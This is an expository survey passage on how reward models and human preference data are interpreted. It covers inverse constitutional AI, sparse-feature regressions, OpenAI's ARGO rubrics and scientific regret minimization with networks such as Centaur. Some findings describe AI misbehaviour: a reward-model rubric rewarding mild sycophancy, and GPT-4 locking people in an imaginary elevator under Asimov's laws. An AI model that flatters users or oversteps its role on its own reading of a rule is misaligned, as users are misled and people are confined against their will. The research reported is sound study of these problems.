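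Nadaf then measured each component's effect directly by replacing its output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and recording how much the score changed. Contributions were a poor guide to these effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, whereas matching rankings would have given a correlation near 1.

On one helpfulness example, the three largest contributions to Skywork's score came from the MLPs in the last three layers, with 5.60 points from the last. Replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31 points, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf explains that the network has parallel routes which compensate when a late component changes, whereas everything downstream depends on the early components. This cannot fully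 explain the result for the last MLP, because only a rescaling step separates it from the score, so no later component could compensate. Part of the mismatch could come from the test. A component that adds five points to the scores of both responses makes a large contribution to each, but swapping its output between them would change very little.

The evidence is also narrow. Nadaf tested one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, and has not yet run the same comparison on autoencoder features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studied these features, but in ordinary language models. In about a third of the cases it selected in GPT-2 and Gemma models, the score used to discover a feature implied little or no effect, but the estimated effect of removing the feature was not negligible.

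Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that a causal test can succeed without confirming that a direction is labeled correctly. He extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and added each one to Skywork's activations. All six raised the score linearly, including "confidence" and "hedging", which ought to be near opposites. Very likely the directions share some feature that the model rewards, perhaps just the appearance of a competent answer, and the labels describe the examples better than the directions.

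*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) constructs an example of a feature that tracks the right property and changes the output when edited, even though the model does not use it. The feature responds to a signal that is disconnected from the output, and editing it affects the output through a normally inactive route. An experimenter who saw only the tracking and the successful edit would naturally conclude that the model uses the feature. To claim that a reward model penalises flattery, a researcher therefore has to show that the supposed flattery feature distinguishes flattery from similar properties, such as politeness and agreement, on examples not used to find it. The researcher also has to show that the unedited model relies on the feature when it scores a response.

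## Turning learned preferences into written principles

A sum of labelled features, like SARM's, is little help to a person judging a new pair of responses, so several groups have tried to extract written principles instead. These are sentences, such as "prefer the more concise answer", that reproduce a set of preferences. Researchers also call a list of such principles a rubric or a constitution. The executor, which applies the principles to responses, is usually another language model.

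### Compressing choices into a constitution

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write the principles and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with a dataset of choices and search for the constitution c that solves

max over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

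where p_o are the original choices and p_M(c) are the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. The model is part of the formula, so the best constitution for one model need not be the best for another.

The search has five steps. A language model reads each pair of responses separately, along with the person's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it. Many proposals are near-duplicates, so the program clusters them by meaning and keeps one at random from each cluster. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. A vote is correct if it matches the person's choice. Finally, the program discards principles that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and keeps the n with the largest surplus of correct votes. Testing and filtering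 matter most, since performance fell on every dataset in the study without them.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial choices that followed three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The constitutions it produced from 30 pairs often closely matched the rules, and a model that followed these constitutions reproduced the choices better than a model without them.

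The results for human choices were harder to interpret. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements about chatbot responses, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well without a constitution as with one. It had evidently learned similar preferences in training, so its accuracy with a constitution doesn't show that the principles helped. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the human choices and extracted a new constitution from 65 reversed pairs. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices on unseen pairs rose from 27 per cent without the constitution to 66 per cent with it. But reversing each of GPT-4o's usual choices would have scored about 73 per cent, so the principles may have conveyed little more than "prefer the worse response". GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

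The method is more convincing as a way to find biases. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 human choices. When one response was formatted more like a numbered list, people chose it 73 per cent of the time in AlpacaEval and 62 per cent in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58 per cent of the relevant choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, but only 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena. These are correlations, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the people choosing may never have had the principles in mind.

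### From differences in meaning to a regression

Inverse constitutional AI can find only the principles that a language model proposes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start from the responses instead. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with a small dictionary of 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.

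A language model reads five pairs of responses on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model uses it alone to label 300 other pairs. If these labels do not correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop the feature. They have not yet used the human choices, so the features show only which preferences the dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair were equally religious, no number of raters could reveal a preference about religion.

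The choices come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how the feature affects the odds of winning among responses of similar length. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

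Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's behaviour the features capture by using all of them together to predict choices, and trained an ordinary reward model for comparison. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average across datasets, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over chance.

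The results behind that average vary widely. The 2026 version of the paper by Movva and colleagues reports 93 per cent for Chatbot Arena, 77 per cent for PRISM and only 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses. The features ignore the user's prompt, which may partly explain the variation. On HH-RLHF, adding information about how the prompt and response interact raised the AUC of embedding-based predictions from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their features therefore describe people's preferences about taste and tone better than they describe how much people value truth.

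Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4 per cent matched at least one feature active for the pair of responses, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. The model that judged the matches was told to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a response for its lists would match a feature for avoiding lists. The result is therefore good evidence that the features identify what raters paid attention to, but weaker evidence that they identify what raters wanted.

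Movva and colleagues compared the top ten principles from their method with the top ten from the older method, inverse constitutional AI, on each of five datasets. Of their 50 principles, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from inverse constitutional AI. Their principles tended to be specific, while the older method's were broad, such as answering the question directly.

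### Datasets that disagree about refusals

In Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusing. A response that refused the user's request had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower than one of equal length that didn't. Movva and colleagues read the pairs on which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct and that the winning response often contained sexual or harmful material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests had a predicted win rate 14 points lower. PRISM's raters penalized chatbots both for declining to express a view on a controversial topic (14 points) and for asserting a definite opinion (8 points).

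Some of this conflict probably arises because the datasets record different people's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own requests, and someone who asked for an erotic story is unlikely to prefer a refusal. Developers often mix such datasets to train a single reward model, and a principle about refusals extracted from the mixture might not match the preferences of any group that contributed to it.

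Movva and colleagues also showed that the refusal feature identifies the right examples. They reversed the preferences in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would give 25), with no loss in other abilities.

Other features are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the raters were rejecting irrelevant content. For instance, a user who wanted ideas for formal outfits got a lecture on renting clothes and buying them second-hand. This resembles the confusion over web addresses in Riggs's study. The principle "Prefer responses that do not mention the environment" would predict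 the raters' choices well but describe their values poorly.

### Searching for a rubric that matches a reward model

OpenAI's method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization or ARGO, takes the reward model itself as its target. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, look for a rubric that makes a language model judge choose as the reward model would. The formal objective is

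min over rubrics of E[ KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) ) ]

where rm and llm are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge assign to the first response winning, and E is the average over pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With only two outcomes it is

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the reward model's probability and q is the judge's. Suppose p is 0.9. A judge that also gives 0.9 incurs no penalty, one that gives 0.6 incurs about 0.23, and one that gives 0.1 incurs about 1.76. The judge therefore has to match the reward model's confidence as well as its verdicts.

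In each round, a second language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. The judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and the program scores the rubric by how closely the judge's choices agree with the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics. The program also rewrites the instructions for the next round based on what worked.

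Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, each trained on the choices of a different population. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A ranks relevance and concrete results highest, and favours usable content such as code, lists and names "even if minor inaccuracies" occur. It also describes a preference for accepting the user's premise and confirming it confidently, which Sodhi and colleagues read as mild sycophancy. The rubric for B rewards doing exactly what the user requested with few extras. It penalises invented facts and false claims of having acted, such as "email sent", and favours refusals under 60 words with little apology.

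The contrast is plausible, but it doesn't isolate a difference in values, because the two populations also saw different prompts and responses. Sodhi and colleagues measured agreement for whole rubrics, so any single line might contribute nothing to it. They also leave open whether deleting an unwanted line and training on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour from a chatbot.

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's judgements reached about 76 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with about 64 per cent for rubrics trained directly on users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices. They do not say whether they scored both sets of rubrics against the same labels. If they scored each set against the kind of labels it was trained on, the gap mainly shows that the reward model's judgements are easier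 to predict than users' choices.

Agreement improved during training as the rubrics specified less about how to reach a decision. Early rubrics for population B contained many rules, including "gates" that capped a response's score if it invented a citation or ignored a required format. Later ones gave each category a weight, for example 30 per cent for fulfilling the task and 20 per cent for accuracy. The last and most accurate rubrics dropped most of the gates and weights and let the judge decide how to combine the categories.

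### Three principles and two verdicts

An invented example shows what such a rubric leaves out. A user asks how to get red wine out of a silk blouse. Response A is a numbered list with exact quantities, one of which is a spoonful of chlorine bleach, which damages silk. Response B is a plain sentence recommending cold water and a mild detergent. A constitution contains three principles, each of which predicted people's earlier choices with the accuracy shown:

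| Principle | Earlier accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response with accurate information | 68% | B |
| Select the response with precise measurements | 62% | A |
| Select the response that uses numbered steps | 60% | A |

An executor that counts votes chooses A by two to one, while one that follows the most reliable applicable principle chooses B, even though both apply all three principles correctly. If the principles have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to one, A's lead over B is w₂ + w₃ − w₁, so A wins only if w₁, the weight on accuracy, is less than half. The constitution doesn't specify the weights. A language model would probably choose B, because it has learned that bleach ruins silk and that a ruined blouse matters more than a tidy list, but the constitution doesn't contain that judgement.

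Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this happens. They separate three jobs: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator assigns each principle a vote on each pair of responses, and an executor turns the votes or the principles into a choice. They ran inverse constitutional AI with six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, selected up to 30 principles each time, and gave the same principles to different executors. One executor, a language model judge, received the principles and both responses. The simpler executors received only the votes.

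They then repeated the experiment with ICAI+, their refined version of the method. It tests candidate principles early on a small sample and discards the weak ones. When a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer sees cases where it succeeded and failed, and rewrites it. The averages on unseen pairs, in per cent, were:

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
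|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Most accurate principle | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose the same response only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figures imply that when they disagreed, the judge matched the human choice about 57 per cent of the time and the majority vote about 43 per cent, so neither seems close to the rule people were using. With ICAI+, the judge matched the human choice in only about 52 per cent of disagreements. The better principles removed most of the judge's advantage in accuracy, but it and the majority vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

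A decision tree can in principle represent any way of combining votes, so one could be used to learn the missing rule from the data, but it may be too large to read. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, whereas a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to look like a list of priorities, whether or not people decide that way.

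The refined principles are partly an attempt to state the missing rule. One from AlpacaEval calls for the most correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This exception settles a conflict that the original list would have left to the executor. But someone still has to decide when detail is excessive, so some of the discretion has only moved from the executor to the annotator.

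### One principle, several readings

Model annotators also disagree about what the principles mean. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models both considered an original principle relevant to a pair, they voted the same way 72.2 per cent of the time. Refining the principles raised this only to 73.0 per cent and slightly reduced agreement about when a principle applies, from 82.8 to 80.9 per cent. A single model given the same original principle twice voted the same way 80.5 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, and the remaining eight points or so seem to be real differences in interpretation.

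A model can use the same written principle to justify opposite decisions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple tried to go out during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in. It later released them because it decided that further confinement would do more harm than good. It based both decisions on the same law. Courts limit this freedom of interpretation with precedents and interpretive rules, and legislatures can redraft a statute that judges keep reading differently. The researchers adapted two of these remedies for AI by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models how to interpret them. Both made a panel of models more consistent on 5,000 scenarios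 drawn from real chatbot conversations.

Clarifying written principles can make judges more consistent without bringing them closer to human judgment. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges apply published rubrics, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had a language model clarify them. On a dataset of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other then rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The language model clarified the clauses without seeing any human ratings, so there was no particular reason for its interpretations to match the experts'.

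Clear wording does not guarantee that judges will apply the same standard. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric that required a response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued for overriding it, but the two judges differed over how heavily to penalise this. Both judges used the same rubric, but GPT-4o-mini was more lenient, giving the higher rating in more than 99 per cent of the cases that the researchers set aside because of such disagreements.

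### What the executor keeps

The obvious remedy is to write down the combining rule as well. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments and made the reward a weighted sum of the scores. Anyone can read the weights, and changing them has predictable effects. Chatbots trained with more weight on fulfilling requests became more helpful but also more harmful, and shifting weight between liberal and conservative arguments changed their political lean, even on topics left out of training.

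This makes much more of the decision explicit than a plain list does, though the initial weights came from language models' rankings, not human choices. A language model also still scores every item, so readers can see the weight on "excessively harsh feedback" but not the point at which feedback becomes excessively harsh.

Could a more capable model supply what a list of principles leaves out? In one experiment in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models were instructed to declare a case undecided whenever each response won on at least one criterion, and not to use majority voting. Six open models without step-by-step reasoning still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 such conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same winner after the responses swapped places, it was the response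 that had won on the majority of criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

But reasoning could not recover a rule that was missing from the rubric. Given only the responses and a rubric without trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, did not state the extra assumption behind its verdict in 29.8 per cent of 400 conflicts. A good judge may well guess the trade-off that most people would make, but the guess is the judge's own, and a reader who wants to criticise it will not find it in the rubric.

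The extracted lists mostly state considerations and whether each one counts for or against an option, sometimes with weights or exceptions. The executor determines the rest, including what the words cover, how strictly to apply them and, unless the list has weights, which consideration takes priority when two conflict.

A second experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests how much the scoring alone can matter. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which people rated responses on separate qualities and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied the rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one quality and worse on none. Applied to each person's own ratings, the rule contradicted that person's overall choice in only 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. Applied instead to the average ratings of other people who had seen the same responses, it contradicted the choice in 28.8 per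 cent. The first figure may be too low, since someone who has already picked a winner may rate it higher on everything. Even so, the rule was the same both times, and people's values differed mostly in how they rated the qualities, which the rule takes as given.

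## Using a trained predictor to build a theory of human judgement

Researchers can extract written principles from preference data, but a person or model still has to weigh them. Psychologists usually write theories of choice as formulas instead. A formula takes a description of the options and returns the probability that a person will choose each one. It includes the weights, so anyone can calculate its predictions. The hard part is discovering what the formula leaves out.

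*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposed using a trained network to improve a formula for human judgement. The researchers use the network's predictions to find where the formula goes wrong, then correct the formula themselves, without looking inside the network.

### Why the network is a better guide than the data

The traditional way to improve a formula is to study the cases where its predictions are furthest from what people did. In a large dataset, many of these cases are flukes. Suppose that people's true tendency in situation x is f(x), that the recorded data are y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ², and that the formula predicts g(x). The average squared gap between the data and the formula is then

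E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term is the formula's real error, and the second is noise that no theory could remove. The largest gaps are especially misleading because the largest chance deviations grow as a dataset covers more situations.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the formula with the network's predictions, f̂(x):

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

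The last two terms come from the network's errors. If they add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the formula's real errors than the data are. More training data reduces the network's errors but not the noise, so the sum should eventually fall below σ². Nobody can check this directly because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed the condition held once the network predicted choices better than the formula did.

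The procedure starts by fitting an unconstrained network and a simple formula to the same choices. The researchers list the cases where the two models' predictions differ most, look for something these cases have in common, add it to the formula as a new term, and fit the formula again. They repeat this until the formula predicts about as well as the network. The method is called "scientific regret minimization" because the errors worth regretting are those that the network's predictions show were avoidable. The search can also pick up patterns peculiar to the dataset, so the researchers then test the new effects in fresh experiments.

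### Whom should the car save?

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people in over two hundred countries whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. It collected about forty million decisions. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The pedestrians were drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs, and could be crossing legally, illegally or where there was no signal.

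The starting formula gave each group a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of kind i in the group and uᵢ is the value of each. The second sum covers moral principles, where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if not, and λₘ is the principle's strength. Agrawal and colleagues began with two principles, which penalized a group if the car had to swerve to save it or if it was crossing illegally. The probability of saving a group is a logistic function of the difference between its value and the other group's, just as a reward model's predictions depend on a difference in scores. The formula had 22 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

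The largest gap between the formula and the data was a fluke. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in its other path, and 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent did. The formula had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Researchers who trusted the data would have looked for a reason why participants preferred to save the animals.

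The largest gaps between the formula and the network occurred in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. In the worst case, the formula predicted that 70 per cent of participants would let the human die. The network predicted 27 per cent, and the true figure was 30 per cent.

Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Suppose a human adds 0.7 to a side's score and an animal adds 0.1, while swerving subtracts 0.3 and crossing illegally subtracts 0.9. If both penalties apply to the human's side, it scores −0.5 against the animal's 0.1, which gives the human a 35 per cent chance of rescue. If a new principle then adds 1.5 to the human's side whenever humans face animals, its score rises to 1.0 and the chance of rescue to 71 per cent.

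Agrawal and colleagues added such a principle, and another that favoured the young over the old, which a second cluster of gaps suggested. The designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied these two contrasts and four others: sex, fitness, social status and the size of the group. Agrawal and colleagues added all six, so some of this step came from knowing how the experiment worked and not from the network. Later rounds added contrasts that the designers had not planned, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's path. The results on unseen dilemmas were:

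| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0 | 0.631 |
| Character values only | 71.9 | 0.779 |
| Both (the starting formula) | 75.6 | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts | 76.0 | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 0.833 |

The final formula matches the network's accuracy and almost matches its AUC. An automatic statistical search that began with 1,562 features never exceeded 75.9 per cent, so the researchers' reading of the gaps helped. But the starting formula was already within 1.2 points of the network, and closing that gap took 189 more weights, for a total of 211.

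At that size the formula is no longer easy to read. Most of the preference for people over animals is in a separate term, worth 1.034, that applies when humans face animals. The individual values of 0.339 for a man, 0.333 for a dog and 0.271 for an old man could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that people care about dogs as much as men. Some terms also overlap so completely that one weight equals the difference between two others. Other sets of weights would give the same predictions, so a single weight means little by itself.

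The process also suggested three new effects. Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people to test them in preregistered experiments. The first effect was that the preference for saving humans over animals seemed not to extend to criminals. When participants chose between a human and a dog, they saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

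The second was that people seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but not if an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were significant. But in the published figures, participants saved the illegally crossing group more often when it included an adult, the reverse of the original data. Unless someone swapped the columns, this effect did not replicate.

The third effect appeared in dilemmas without a crossing signal. If the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or for a large person rather than an athlete, participants treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. They did not treat a woman or an athlete in the car's path this way. All eight predictions about this effect held, including four of no significant difference.

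### A ladder of theories about gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) took a similar approach to choices between gambles, for which theorists have been writing formulas for almost 300 years. The researchers collected people's decisions on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then built a series of networks, each with fewer assumptions than the last.

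The classical theory, expected utility, values a gamble as

V = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, and u is a curve that converts money into how much it matters to the person. Theorists usually choose the curve by hand. Peterson and colleagues had a small network learn the best one, and the resulting theory predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4 per cent of problems. Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a subjective one, π(pᵢ), and with learned curves it reached 82.3 per cent. A network with no such assumptions, which received both gambles at once, reached 84.8 per cent. Much of its advantage came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered, which neither of the classical theories allows.

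Peterson and colleagues then looked at the problems where a classical theory fell furthest short of this network. In one group of problems, every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other. Another group contrasted likely losses with high uncertainty. Their "mixture of theories" therefore blends two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles, and gives a fixed probability to choosing an obviously worse gamble. The mixture reached 84.15 per cent, nearly the same as the unconstrained network.

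Readers can plot all four curves and recognise them. One utility curve gives losses more weight than gains, as psychologists have long claimed people do, and the other treats the two alike. But a pair of neural networks still sets how much weight each curve gets, so, as with written principles, the considerations are easier to state than the rule for combining them. Peterson and colleagues found that the best and worst payoffs and the spread between outcomes best predicted which utility curve dominates, which describes the switching but doesn't fully explain it.

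Peterson and colleagues' data also suggest that good theories of choice may be complicated. Formulas written by people predicted choices better than the networks when both had only as much data as earlier studies, but worse with much more. Peterson and colleagues think small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple.

### Centaur as a general-purpose reference

Both of these studies needed a huge dataset about one kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a general predictor that could remove this need. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. For participants it had not seen, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about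 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. It predicted better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent reliable. The study had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network on its data alone.

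DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, read the choices and proposed that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and evaluated it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula's AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

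In every choice that Centaur predicted well and the formula missed, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a more reliable expert had approved it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the formula's strict order of steps with a weighted average of two rules. One counts approvals, and the other, "take the best", follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

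Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine simple rules instead of weighing all the experts' opinions, but the formula may allow another reading. Counting gives the experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their version of take-the-best gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the best expert outweighs the other three combined. Averaging the two scores gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which is also a way of weighing every opinion. The weighing theory that lost the comparison had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the result may be evidence against those particular weights rather than against weighing in general.

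In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replaced the human researcher with a program that finds the choices Centaur predicts noticeably better than the current formula. The program sends these choices and the formula's code to a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. After five rounds on the same product study, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best formula scored 71.73. Several of the formulas gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which is much the same pattern the human researchers had found.

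Agrawal and colleagues wanted a person at this step partly to reject meaningless features. They cited networks for reading medical images that had learned to use details peculiar to one hospital. If this step is automated, a language model might write such a detail into a formula without anyone checking whether it makes psychological sense.

### The criticisms of Centaur

Much of the criticism concerns how Centaur makes its predictions. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model that receives someone's earlier choices can predict later ones without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that such patterns account for much of Centaur's advantage. Centaur predicted better than specialised models even when they removed the task, and worse on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

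Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks in the study. It predicted better with the original instructions, which suggests that it makes some use of them, although the altered prompts were also unlike its training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out that neither of the earlier studies separated the content of the prompts from their format, and extends the tests from four experiments to 32.

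A second criticism is that predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which one of two options usually gives a reward, and halfway through the two options swap. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most turns, but if it plays the game itself, it may never switch. When Centaur played, it never switched in some runs, and plain Llama came closer to the expected behaviour despite predicting less accurately.

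Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on its own in another game, where it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but examined how often Centaur chose the better option as the number of remaining turns changed, and did not find the human pattern. Both results can be right, since a model can match people's totals but reach them in a different way.

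Other critics deny that such a predictor explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduces the spread of human strategies on a well-known planning task but has no explicit mechanism for planning. Binz and colleagues described turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so they agree with their critics that the theory doesn't exist yet.

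Regret minimization can still work despite most of this, because it needs only accurate predictions from the network, and the formula provides the explanation. The shortcut is a bigger problem, because if Centaur predicts a choice from the participant's habit of alternating, researchers could mistake the habit for a principle missing from their formula and add a term for something people do not care about. This probably did not happen in the product study, where the formula uses only the experts' ratings and still matches Centaur.

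### Fitting a theory of politeness to language models

A psychological formula can also serve as a template for describing what a network values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed one that describes polite speech. Someone has tasted a friend's bad cake and must choose among eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each remark a utility:

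U = ω₁·U_inf + ω₂·U_soc + ω₃·U_pre

The first part of the utility measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and the second measures how good it makes the friend feel. The third measures how well the remark projects a chosen balance, φ, between honesty and kindness, where 1 is pure information and 0 is pure kindness. The higher a remark's utility, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

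In the original study, people trying to be informative had a φ of 0.49, and people trying to be kind had 0.37. Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' φ in the expected directions, but by much more than they shifted people's. When the models had no instructions about goals, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised φ by about 0.2. In smaller open models, most of the change during preference training came in the first quarter, and the base model had a more lasting effect than the preference data. This fits what Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

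The fitted weights are easy to interpret because psychologists had already defined what they mean. They show how much a language model favours honesty, kindness and self-presentation, but fitting the formula cannot reveal a fourth consideration. If a model also avoided some remarks because they resembled insults in its training data, that avoidance would be counted as one or more of the three. On unseen responses, the fitted formula had half the error of one with random weights (0.03 against 0.06), so it has some predictive value, but other influences may also matter. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better.

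### What chess has and values lack

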